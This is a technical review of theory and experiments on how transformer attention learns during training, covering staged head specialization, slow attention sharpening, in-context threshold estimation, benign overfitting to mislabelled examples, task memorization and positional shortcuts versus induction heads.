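When a task requires several attention patterns, training can finish some of them while others are still on a plateau. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generate sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions. Each group has its own matrix that maps its tokens to a prediction, and the size of the matrix determines the group's importance. The natural solution would be to use a separate attention head for each group.

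All three heads first concentrate on the most important group. Later, one moves to the second group, and eventually another moves to the third. Yüksel and colleagues confirmed these stages by comparing the full model's predictions with those of models limited to the last 4, 8 or 12 positions. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of each limited model in turn. When all groups were equally important, the full model first learned one pattern and then the other two together. When all heads started with identical weights, it learned only one pattern.

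The model also completed fewer stages when the dataset was below certain sizes, though the patterns it did learn were correct. Its validation loss was lowest when it used only the more important groups. With 600 samples, attention concentrated on two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after the output weights had begun to fit noise in the training data. This is direct evidence that finite data can leave selection unfinished in a way that more training does not fix.

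The theory covers a regression version of the task, trained by population gradient flow. It assumes that each group is a single position, attention depends only on position, and the feature matrices are orthogonal. If all heads start identical and slightly favour the most important feature, they converge to it together, each contributing an equal part of the output. If their starting weights differ by at most a small $\epsilon$, they stay within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of this common path for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. Squaring $\epsilon$, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore doubles the time for which the heads are guaranteed to stay this close.

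A further theorem shows that, under suitable starting conditions, the head that leaves the group shifts all its attention mass to the second feature as time goes to infinity. The theorem applies to a reduced system in which the other heads adjust instantly. It assumes that the departing head does not return to the first feature, and it gives no rate of convergence.

The proof shows why a rate would be informative. Suppose the departing head splits its attention equally between the first two positions and doubles its output weights. Its output then contains the right contribution from the second position and an unwanted one from the first. The other heads can cancel the unwanted part exactly, so the prediction is correct even though half of this head's attention is on the wrong position. A family of such solutions has the same loss. In the reduced system, the head leaves these solutions only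 because it still has some attention on irrelevant positions, and the speed at which its attention to the first position shrinks depends on how much remains there. A finite run could therefore stop near a split solution with almost perfect predictions.

### Attention that keeps sharpening, but ever more slowly

After the plateau, the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues approaches saturation at the same slow rate as the sparse token selection model. Once the output scale has settled at its best value for the current attention, the loss is about $(1-a)^2/(2(T-1))$, and following its gradient gives

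$$1 - a \approx \sqrt{\frac{T-1}{2t}}.$$

For $T = 4{,}096$, the plateau lasts about 41,000 units of time, but the mass takes about 205,000 to reach 0.9 and 20 million to reach 0.99. At 0.99 the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about $10^{-8}$, so the long approach to saturation has almost no effect on predictions in this task.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves that attention in a related softmax model converges to a single position under gradient flow. The model could have fitted the same output with attention spread over several positions, so the concentration comes from the training dynamics. But the theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, and the last example shows that a long run can remain far from such a limit.

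How quickly attention sharpens depends on how the loss falls as the attention scale $\beta$, the overall size of the scores, grows. If the loss is proportional to $\beta^{-r}$, its gradient is proportional to $\beta^{-r-1}$, and gradient flow makes $\beta$ grow as $t^{1/(r+2)}$.

| Loss as a function of scale | Growth of the scale | Loss over time |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-2\beta}$ | $\tfrac12 \ln t$ | $t^{-1}$ |
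| $\beta^{-1}$ | $t^{1/3}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| $\beta^{-2}$ | $t^{1/4}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ |

The exponential case arises when the right token's score exceeds every wrong token's by a fixed multiple of the scale, as in sparse token selection. The second case arises when some inputs are nearly ambiguous. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) analyzes the gap between the two highest scores, divided by $\beta$. The softmax can clearly separate the two candidates only if this gap is larger than about $1/\beta$. If the data contain arbitrarily small gaps, a fraction of inputs proportional to $1/\beta$ remains unresolved, which leaves a part of the loss that is also proportional to $1/\beta$. The paper proves this for a wide class of loss functions, provided the layer has already found the right directions and only its scale is too small.

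Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also examined Pythia, a family of open language models. Late in training, the scores of some attention heads grew roughly as $t^{1/3}$, with time measured by the sum of the learning rates, and the loss fell with the same exponent. The scores in the final softmax over the vocabulary did not grow in this way. They conclude that attention is probably what slows the fall in the loss. The matching exponents support this but cannot prove it, because in other theories power laws come from the structure of the data. If Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore are right, attention in these models was still sharpening when training ended.

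### Learning a threshold in context

The $t^{1/4}$ case comes from *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, where Le, Lok and colleagues combine it with a bound for finite data. Each task consists of numbers $X_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with label $Y_i = 1$ if $X_i$ is at most a threshold $\alpha$ and $Y_i = 0$ otherwise. The layer has to estimate $\alpha$, which changes from task to task. A good rule is to return the largest positive example, which is 0.55 if the positive examples are 0.2 and 0.55 and the negative ones are 0.7 and 0.9. With $N$ examples, this estimate is typically about $1/N$ below the threshold.

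The layer gives example $i$ an attention weight proportional to $e^{\lambda Y_i + \mu X_i}$ and returns the weighted average of the $X_i$. Its only two trainable parameters are the label score $\lambda$, which increases the weight on positive examples, and the attention scale $\mu$, which increases the weight on large values. To give the positive example 0.55 more weight than the negative example 0.9, the layer needs $\lambda > 0.35\mu$. Training thresholds lie between $\rho$ and $1-\rho$, and handling all of them requires a ratio $\lambda/\mu$ of about $1-\rho$.

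Under the population gradient, the ratio first moves to this value, and then both parameters grow without bound. Suppose the ratio is right and the context is very long. The attention weights on the positive examples then increase exponentially up to $\alpha$, with mean and variance

$$\alpha - \frac1\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1{\mu^2}.$$

The error is therefore $-1/\mu$. The derivative of the output with respect to $\mu$ equals the variance of the $X_i$ under the attention weights, which is $1/\mu^2$. Their product gives the useful gradient, so up to a constant

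$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \approx \frac{1}{\mu^3}, \qquad \mu \approx (4t)^{1/4}.$$

The scale $\mu$ never stops growing as the gradient shrinks, but doubling it takes 16 times as much total training time and only halves the error. In a numerical solution with $\rho = 0.2$, $\mu$ started at 20 with a ratio of 0.35, fell to 15.4 while the ratio corrected itself, and then grew as predicted, with $\mu^4$ almost exactly linear in time. At $\mu = 40$, the largest error over all training thresholds was 0.031 and $\mu^3\,d\mu/dt$ was 0.52. If that product stayed constant, $\mu$ would take another 18 million units of time to grow from 40 to 80.

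### How far the proof goes on a fixed dataset

Now suppose there are only $m$ training tasks with $n$ examples each, and full-batch gradient descent reuses them at every step. As attention concentrates, the sampling error shrinks along with the gradient, but more slowly. Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error relative to the useful gradient is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu L}{m}} + \frac{\mu L}{m} + \frac{\mu}{n},$$

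where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. While this stays below a fixed constant, each step still increases the scale and cannot push the ratio out of the range where predictions are accurate. The proof does not need the finite-data run to stay close to the population path at every moment, which would be hard to show for such a long run.

A rough calculation explains the terms. The attention mass on negative examples is negligible for most tasks, but it is about $1/\mu$ when the threshold lies within about $1/\mu$ of the lower limit $\rho$. In those tasks, negative examples can be far from the threshold, so they raise the variance from order $1/\mu^2$ to order $1/\mu$. This makes the gradient about $\mu$ times as large as on a typical task. Only about one task in $\mu$ is like this, so a substantial part of the gradient comes from roughly $m/\mu$ tasks and has a relative error of about $\sqrt{\mu/m}$.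 Within a context, attention likewise depends on the roughly $n/\mu$ examples that lie within $1/\mu$ of the threshold.

The guarantee therefore reaches a scale of about

$$\mu \approx \frac{\min(m,n)}{\ln(mn)},$$

after a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of this scale divided by the step size.

For $m = n = 10{,}000$ and with all constants dropped, the scale is $10{,}000/\ln(10^8) \approx 540$. Its fourth power is $8.7 \times 10^{10}$, so the number of steps the guarantee requires is roughly $10^{11}$ divided by the step size. Even with the step size of 400 from the experiments, that is about 200 million full-batch steps, each using 100 million labelled examples. The useful gradient at this scale is around $6 \times 10^{-9}$, and only about 18 tasks fall in the critical range near $\rho$. The trained layer's error is about $1/540 \approx 0.002$. The largest positive example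 in a new context of 10,000 would typically be within 0.0001 of the threshold, so the layer is still much less accurate than the rule it approximates.

These numbers mark the point where the proof stops, and Le and colleagues say explicitly that further training may improve accuracy.

Their experiments suggest that the bound is conservative. They trained on seven combinations of $m$ and $n$ between 128 and 512, with 30 datasets for each, up to the scale in the formula above. In all 210 runs, the attention scale stayed within 30 per cent of its value under population training. In 209 of them, the prediction error at each of three checkpoints was at most three times the inverse of the formula's scale. In a smaller test with six datasets per combination, they continued until the population run reached a scale of 60. The formula gives only 13 for $m = n = 128$, yet the runs on finite data still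 tracked the population run reliably. They did not look for the point at which tracking fails.

They also froze the trained layer and tested it on new tasks. With contexts of 4,096 examples, the 95th-percentile error at the worst threshold tested fell from 0.160 to 0.027 as $m = n$ rose from 64 to 512. The decline was almost exactly proportional to the inverse of the predicted scale, as the theorem suggests. However, the formula also set the stopping time, so layers with larger datasets trained longer and reached sharper attention. The comparison confirms the accuracy at the prescribed stopping times, but it does not rule out that the smaller datasets could have supported more training.

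Sharper attention helps only if the labels are reliable. At $\mu = 40$, randomly flipping 1 per cent of the labels in new contexts caused large errors that longer contexts did not remove. If the threshold is 0.5 and an example at 0.95 has a false positive label, its score exceeds that of the largest true positive by about $40 \times 0.45 = 18$, so it receives nearly all the attention. Label errors did much less harm when they occurred only very close to the threshold.

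The result also requires attention to be concentrated at the start. The initial $\mu$ must exceed a constant that does not depend on the dataset, although the ratio $\lambda/\mu$ may be wrong. Training with the population gradient fails if both parameters start at zero, because the layer then returns 0.5 for every task and the gradient contributions from thresholds above and below 0.5 cancel. In the experiments, runs that started near zero left this point slowly, and the loss after a fixed training time depended strongly on the initial scale. Whether every small nonzero start eventually leads to the right rule remains open.

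## Fitting the training examples through irrelevant tokens

By memorizing, a layer trained on a fixed corpus can put nearly all its attention on the wrong token and still fit every example.

### How attention recognizes a training example

Suppose each irrelevant token is a vector of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its squared length is about $\sigma^2 d$, while its inner product with an irrelevant token from another example is typically about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ in size. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, these are 10,000 and 100, so irrelevant tokens from different examples are nearly orthogonal.

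The score of a token $x$ is $x^\top q$, where the trained weights determine the vector $q$. If training adds a small multiple $c$ of one noise token to $q$, that token's score rises by $10{,}000\,c$, but the score of a noise token in another sequence changes by only about $100\,c$. Even if training does this for 100 examples with random signs, the combined effect on any other noise token's score is only about $1{,}000\,c$. Training can therefore raise or lower the attention to a noise token separately in each of the 100 examples.

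The population gradient cannot adjust attention to the noise in individual examples. In full-batch training, each example contributes a fraction $1/n$ of the gradient, so the effect of its noise on its own scores is proportional to $\sigma^2 d/n$ and vanishes as $n$ grows, but the effect of a feature that many examples share does not shrink.

### Flipped labels and a fixed classifier

*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) studies what happens when some training labels are wrong. "Benign overfitting" means that a model fits even the wrong labels and still predicts well on new data.

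Each sequence has $T$ tokens and belongs to one of two classes, whose signals are orthogonal vectors of length $\|\mu\|$. The relevant token is the signal of the sequence's class plus Gaussian noise. Weakly relevant tokens contain a signal scaled down by a small factor $\rho$, and one of them, the confusing token, has the signal of the wrong class. All other tokens are pure noise. A fraction $\eta$ of the training labels are flipped.

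The layer has no positional information, and its output is

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\nu^\top x_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight and $\nu$ is a classifier that already distinguishes the two signals. Full-batch gradient descent trains only the attention, so the layer can fit a flipped label only by moving attention away from the relevant token. Suppose the relevant token contributes $+1$, the confusing token $-0.1$ and the others nothing. The output becomes negative only when the confusing token has more than ten times the attention mass of the relevant one.

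The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

If $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, the layer attends to the relevant token in both clean and mislabelled examples. It then fits the clean labels but not the flipped ones, and has a low error on fresh data. Sakamoto and Sato call this the not-overfitting case.

If $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $1/n$, attention still goes to the relevant token on clean examples, but on mislabelled ones it first moves away from the relevant token and then concentrates on the confusing token. In this benign case, the layer fits every training label, and its error on fresh data is still low after longer training.

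For benign overfitting, the theorem also requires a strong enough signal, with $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ at least of order $d^{-1/4}$. Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting when $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is far below $d^{-1/2}$, because chance overlaps between noise tokens outweigh the signal. For $d = 10{,}000$ these values are 0.1 and 0.01, and the theorem does not cover the range between them.

The proof's two conditions for the benign case can both hold only if $n$ is much smaller than $d^{1/4}$. With 100 examples, $d$ would have to be well above 100 million, although similar behaviour appears in simulations with much smaller $d$.

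### Crossing the boundary as the number of examples grows

A calculation for the first gradient step shows where the comparison with $1/n$ comes from. Attention starts out nearly uniform. The update then raises the score of the relevant token on a clean example and lowers it equally on a mislabelled one. Ignoring the weaker pushes on other tokens, the change in $q$ is proportional to

$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} x_{\text{rel}} \;-\! \sum_{\text{mislabelled}}\! x_{\text{rel}}\Big],$$

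where $x_{\text{rel}}$ is the relevant token of each example. Half of the examples share a given class signal. Of these, a fraction $1-\eta$ add the signal and a fraction $\eta$ subtract it. The score of a relevant token in the training set therefore changes by

$$\frac{1-2\eta}{2}\,\|\mu\|^2 \;\pm\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

with a plus for clean examples and a minus for mislabelled ones. The second term is the example's own noise. For mislabelled examples, the change is negative when

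$$n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 < \frac{2}{1-2\eta}.$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 1$, $\|\mu\|^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the value of $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 0.1 and the sign changes at $n = 25$. Changing the step size would multiply all scores in the table by the same factor.

| Examples $n$ | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Relevant token, clean example | Relevant token, mislabelled example | Relevant token, fresh sequence | Typical size of a fresh noise token's score |
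|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,400 | −600 | 400 | 36 |
| 20 | 2 | 900 | −100 | 400 | 29 |
| 50 | 5 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 | 500 | 300 | 400 | 20 |

With 10 or 20 examples, the update moves attention away from the relevant token on mislabelled sequences. With 50 or more, the shared signal outweighs the noise from individual examples, and attention moves towards the relevant token on every sequence.

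The two columns for fresh sequences show that the overfitting is benign. On a fresh sequence, the relevant token leads by about 400, while noise tokens get random scores of about 20 to 40. The noise that $q$ picked up in training is nearly orthogonal to everything in the new sequence, so the selection rule fails only on the mislabelled training examples.

With a weaker signal, such as $\|\mu\|^2 = 10$, training on 20 examples raises the relevant token's score in a fresh sequence by only 4, while noise tokens get random scores of about 22. The layer can still memorize its training set, because each example's own noise changes that example's score by 500, but its attention on fresh sequences is close to random.

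### What softmax changes later in training

After the first step, the softmax factor $a(1-a)$ weights the examples unequally. Suppose 90 clean examples have an attention mass of $a = 0.99$ on the relevant token and 10 mislabelled ones have $a = 0.5$. The factors add up to 0.89 for the clean examples and 2.5 for the mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled examples dominate the update. Sakamoto and Sato therefore have to bound the ratio of these factors between examples throughout training. They point out that this difficulty did not arise in earlier analyses of benign overfitting in linear models and two-layer networks.

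The same factor determines how fast the scores grow. Let $\Lambda$ be the relevant token's score lead on a clean example, and suppose it grows at the rate $r\,a(1-a)$. If the other $T-1$ tokens have equal scores, then

$$\frac{1}{a(1-a)} = 2 + 2\cosh\big(\Lambda - \ln(T-1)\big).$$

Integrating shows that $2\Lambda + 2\sinh(\Lambda - \ln(T-1))$ grows linearly in time, so once the lead $\Lambda$ is large, it grows only logarithmically. Sakamoto and Sato use essentially the same function in their proof, with $T$ in place of $T-1$.

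In the benign regime, the shared signal accounts for only a small part of that growth, proportional to $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The signal controls attention on fresh sequences only once the logarithm of the training time is of order $1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, so the time in the theorem contains the factor $\exp\big(1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)\big)$. This factor is about 7 for $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 0.5$ and 22,000 for 0.1. Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has fitted the training data.

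### Why test accuracy is a weak check on selection

Sakamoto and Sato simulated all three cases with 20 examples of eight tokens each, $\sigma = 1$ and 20 per cent of labels flipped. The table adds the accuracy that uniform attention would reach. In their simulations, $\nu$ is proportional to the difference between the two class signals, so this accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|/4)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

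| $d$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Uniform attention, calculated | Attention on mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.89 | Confusing token or irrelevant tokens |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Confusing token |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Relevant token |

In the first row, harmful overfitting leaves the layer about as accurate as if it had never learned to select anything, while perfect selection would reach an accuracy of 0.9998. In the other two rows, uniform attention would already classify almost every new sequence correctly, because the classifier responds much more strongly to the signal than to the noise. Test accuracy can therefore stay high both because memorized noise barely affects new sequences and because the fixed classifier can work well even when attention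 is poor.

The second row also shows that the boundary at $1/n$ holds only up to a constant. For $\eta = 0.2$, the boundary is at $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 3.3$ according to the first-step calculation, but the layer still overfits at 4. Clean examples probably saturate first and leave the mislabelled ones with more influence.

### When the output weights also have to learn

According to Sakamoto and Sato, two 2024 papers examined related cases. Jiang and colleagues analysed a vision transformer without flipped labels, and Magen and colleagues allowed flipped labels but followed training for only two gradient steps.

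Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, train the value matrix together with the key and query matrices. Their sequences have two tokens, a signal and a noise vector. They also place the boundary at order $\mathrm{SNR}^2 \approx 1/n$, but their boundary separates benign from harmful overfitting instead of no overfitting from benign overfitting.

The trained value matrix can explain the difference. In Sakamoto and Sato's model, the classifier already responds correctly to the signal, so memorization affects only which token the layer selects. Here the value matrix must also learn to respond correctly to the signal. When $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, fitting each example's own noise reduces the training loss faster than learning the shared signal, so the value matrix may never learn a useful response to it.

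Zhang, Wu and colleagues divide each case into three phases. Above the boundary, the phases are initialization, signal learning and convergence. The bound on the test error starts at the flip probability $\alpha$ plus a constant, and in the last phase the excess over $\alpha$ falls exponentially with the fourth power of the elapsed time. Below the boundary, the phases are initialization, noise learning and divergence, in which the training loss becomes small but the test loss stays above a constant (0.483 for $\alpha = 0$ and 0.721 for $\alpha = 1/2$).

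These bounds are hard to compare because the benign bound counts wrong predictions, while the harmful one uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. A model that always gives both labels probability one half has a cross-entropy of 0.693, so for $\alpha = 0$ the harmful bound does not show that the model is as bad as guessing.

The paper's definition of the data also causes a problem with the label noise, because the signal token follows the observed label, so flipping the label also flips the signal. Attending to the signal then fits the flipped examples too, and the signal never conflicts with a wrong label. As stated, the result describes the competition between signal and noise better than it describes mislabelled data.

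When signal and noise have equal length, the theorem requires the dimension $d$ to be at least $n^4\epsilon^{-4}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\epsilon$ is the target training loss. For 20 examples and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $d$ must be at least $1.6 \times 10^{13}$, but the experiments use weight matrices of dimension 512. In the experiments, attention moved towards the signal token in the benign case and towards the noise token in the harmful case, as the theory predicts.

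Zhang, Wu and colleagues mapped test loss for 2 to 20 examples and flip probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, and the maps show a boundary with roughly the predicted shape. However, they also write that test loss rises with both the amount of data and the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the opposite of their theorem, so the maps support the theorem only weakly.

### Fitting with almost unchanged attention

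Training loss can also fall without much change in the attention weights. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, prove this for a layer with $m$ independent heads, each followed by one neuron:

$$f(X) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\sigma\big(U_i^\top a_i(X)\big).$$

Here $a_i(X)$ is the average of the tokens weighted by head $i$'s attention, $U_i$ and $c_i$ are trainable output weights, and $\sigma$ is now a smooth activation function. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on $n$ fixed examples. After every step, a projection keeps each head's key-query matrix within $\rho_w/\sqrt m$ of its random starting value.

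Tokens and queries have length at most one, so each score can change by at most $\rho_w/\sqrt m$. For $\rho_w = 3$ and 10,000 heads, this limit is 0.03. A position that starts with an attention mass of 0.10 can then reach at most 0.106. With 256 heads, the largest number in the experiments, it can reach about 0.14.

Such small changes are enough because there are so many heads. If each of the $m$ heads changes its output by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a useful direction, their sum, multiplied by the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$, changes by order one. The model then relies on many random attention patterns instead of one learned selection rule, and it behaves almost like a linear regression on features fixed at the start. This is known as the kernel regime.

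After $\tau$ steps, with high probability and up to constants, the training loss of the averaged weights is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{D\ln(n/\delta)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{D^3}{m}},$$

where $D$ is the token dimension plus a term logarithmic in $m$, and $\delta$ is an allowed failure probability. The first term falls with longer training and the others with more heads. Since $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from a thousand to a million examples roughly doubles the number of heads needed to keep the second term small. The bound doesn't depend on sequence length, because the derivative of softmax attention is a weighted covariance of the tokens, which stays bounded however many tokens there are.

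In simulations on 5,000 sequences of 16 tokens, the smallest training loss fell at about the predicted rate, $1/\sqrt m$, as the number of heads $m$ rose from 8 to 256. The labels came from a function in the class the theorem covers.

Arda and colleagues bound only the training loss, so the model may have memorized the training examples or may generalize to new data. The projection also keeps the weights near their initial values, and the theorem does not show that they would stay there without it.

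### Memorizing a finite set of tasks

A model that learns in context can also memorize whole tasks. A 2023 study of in-context regression by Raventós and colleagues was among the earlier ones to link the ability to handle new tasks to the diversity of training tasks. Later experiments confirmed this. For instance, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in every setting it examined, transformers changed from a memorizing to a generalizing strategy as the number of training tasks grew.

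Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, measured where this change occurs. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Each chain has its own table of transition probabilities between ten symbols. A model can either generalize, by estimating the table from the sequence at hand, or memorize all $K$ tables and use the sequence only to identify the right one.

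Below about 94 chains, the model memorized. Above that number, it first learned to generalize, and the time this took did not depend on the number of chains, $K$. If $K$ was below about 7,000, the model switched to memorizing after enough further training. This second threshold is estimated from a curve fitted to the time between the two changes, which grew roughly as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$. By this formula, the generalizing stage lasts 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Stopping training early could therefore preserve the general rule when $K$ is between about 94 and 7,000.

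This kind of memorization can occur even when every training sequence is new, because the number of chains is finite. Given infinitely many sequences from 50 chains, a model still reaches the lowest possible loss by memorizing their 50 tables. Detecting the problem requires testing on new chains, because new sequences from the same chains would not reveal it.

The generalizing and memorizing models both use the first layer to attend to the previous symbol, but their second layers differ. In the generalizing model, the second layer forms an induction head, which focuses on part of the sequence. In the memorizing model, it spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages information about neighbouring pairs into one vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the other chain's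 table. Memorization can therefore leave attention diffuse, whereas with mislabelled examples it concentrates attention on a wrong token.

The lower threshold seems to depend on which strategy develops first. Among models trained on 94 chains from 64 random seeds, some learned to generalize early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. When Gibson and colleagues slowed how quickly the induction head learned, without changing the model's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the model the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold probably reflects capacity, since in a reduced model it depended mainly on the size of the identifying vector and on the network that turns that vector into a prediction.

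For a single linear attention layer, we can directly count how many tasks are needed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* trains such a layer on $P$ regression prompts, each with its own task. The prediction is linear in $D(D+1)$ trainable weights, where $D$ is the input dimension, so fitting the prompts means solving $P$ linear equations. If there are no more prompts than weights, gradient flow without weight decay can generally fit all the answers exactly, even if they are wrong. For $D = 20$, it can fit up to 420 prompts this way.

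### Pretrained models with mislabelled data

Sakamoto and Sato also tested their account on real images and text. They reinitialized the last layer's attention weights in pretrained models (ViT for images and BERT for text) and trained only those weights for 2,000 epochs, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. Each cell below gives the training loss followed by the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

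| Dataset | 20 examples | 200 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00 / 88.5 | 0.01 / 90.0 | 0.03 / 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.00 / 95.9 | 0.07 / 95.1 | 0.12 / 95.1 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (medical images) | 0.00 / 76.2 | 0.00 / 78.5 | 0.02 / 81.0 |
| BreastMNIST (medical images) | 0.07 / 74.1 | 0.14 / 77.1 | not tested |
| AG-news (news topics) | 0.00 / 83.6 | 0.00 / 82.2 | 0.00 / 77.6 |
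| TREC (question types) | 0.00 / 80.1 | 0.02 / 78.3 | 0.05 / 78.5 |

Sakamoto and Sato interpret the results on MNIST and PneumoniaMNIST as close to benign overfitting, because accuracy rose with more data even though the models fitted nearly all labels. On CIFAR-10 and TREC, the models fitted the training set less closely as the dataset grew, as the theory predicts for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. They say the models did not overfit on BreastMNIST.

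A simple calculation suggests that even there, the model fitted some of the wrong labels. If a model cannot tell which 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, its average cross-entropy cannot fall below

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

If the training loss is cross-entropy, every value in the table is well below this limit.

The AG-news result looks like harmful overfitting. Training loss stayed at zero while accuracy fell by six percentage points as the training set grew from 20 to 1,000 examples. The larger dataset did not make the overfitting benign, and may have made it worse by adding more wrong labels for the model to memorize.

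These results show that attention weights in a pretrained model can fit wrong labels with or without a clear loss of accuracy. They are less informative about the mechanism, because the table reports no attention weights and tokens in real data are not marked as relevant or irrelevant. Earlier layers also mix information between positions, so by the last layer a token that looks irrelevant in the input may carry the class signal.

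## Positional shortcuts that infinite data does not remove

The more examples a training set has, the harder it is for a layer to fit them through their noise tokens. More data also corrects some positional shortcuts, which a layer learns from accidents of layout when it is trained on too few sequences. But the population gradient itself produces other positional shortcuts, so these remain even with infinite data.

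*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a fully connected network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons are always in the other two. The network classifies new images with this arrangement well, but does no better than chance when location no longer predicts the class. It has learned location instead of shape, and a million more images of the same kind would not help, because location and shape would indicate the same class in every image. Geirhos and colleagues add that large real datasets also contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

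### Copying the token after a trigger

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove a similar result for attention. Each sequence in their task consists of $\ell_1$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger, an output token, $\ell_2$ more irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again, so the input has length $T = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + 3$. The layer has to predict the output token. The vocabulary has $N$ tokens, of which $N_{\text{trg}}$ can serve as triggers. Every token in a sequence other than the trigger is a random non-trigger.

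In training, the two gaps are always equal, so $\ell_1 = \ell_2 = \ell$, although $\ell$ can vary between sequences. The output token is then always at position $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$. For $\ell = 3$, the last trigger is at position 9 and the output token at position 5. Two selection rules therefore fit every training sequence:

- The content rule is "attend to the token that follows an earlier copy of the last token". This is what an induction head does.
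- The positional rule is "attend to position $(T+1)/2$".

Only the content rule still works when the gaps differ. With $\ell_1 = 1$ and $\ell_2 = 5$, the last trigger is again at position 9, but the output token is at position 3. Kawata and colleagues say a layer generalizes if it gives the right token the highest probability for every pair of gaps up to a maximum total length.

The model is one softmax layer with a merged key-query matrix $W$ and a merged output-value matrix $V$, both starting at zero. Each token's embedding is a list of three one-hot vectors, for its position, its identity and the previous token's identity. Training takes one gradient step on $V$ and then one large step on $W$.

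### How one gradient step creates both rules

Attention starts out uniform, so the first step links each answer to everything that occurs in its sequences. The strongest links are to two features: being the answer token and coming directly after it. In a training sequence, position $\ell+2$ has the first feature and position $\ell+3$ has the second. These positions help the prediction most, so the attention step raises their scores.

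When the update changes the score of position $j$, it adds a multiple of $u_j u_T^\top$ to $W$, where $u_j$ is the embedding at position $j$ and $u_T$ is the embedding of the last token. This links every feature of the token at position $j$ to every feature of the last token. For $j = \ell+2$ and trigger $w$, it links two features of the selected token to two features of the last token.

| | Last token is at position $T$ | Last token is $w$ |
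|---|---|---|
| Selected token is at position $\ell+2$ | Positional rule | Attend to $\ell+2$ after $w$, whatever the length |
| Selected token follows $w$ | Attend to the token after $w$, but only at length $T$ | Content rule |

Kawata and colleagues leave out the two mixed entries to explain the mechanism. Let $q_\ell$ be the probability of gap length $\ell$ in training, and let $m = (T-3)/2$ be the gap length that the position of the last trigger suggests. With $z_j$ for the token at position $j$, the scores after the attention step are then proportional to

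$$s_j = \underbrace{\frac{q_m}{2m+3}\,\mathbf{1}[\,j = m+2 \text{ or } m+3\,]}_{\text{position}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}}\sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{2\ell+3}\,\mathbf{1}[\,z_{j-1} = z_T\,]}_{\text{content}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The denominators are sequence lengths. They appear because uniform attention gives the right token only $1/T$ of the mass, so a long sequence pushes more weakly than a short one.

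Varying the gap length weakens the positional part. Sequences with a gap of 10 link position 23 to position 12, while sequences with a gap of 11 link position 25 to position 13, so each positional link is trained by only some of the sequences. But the content link for a trigger is the same at every gap length, so all sequences with that trigger strengthen it. Adding triggers has the opposite effect, since it splits the content part between triggers but leaves the positional part unchanged.

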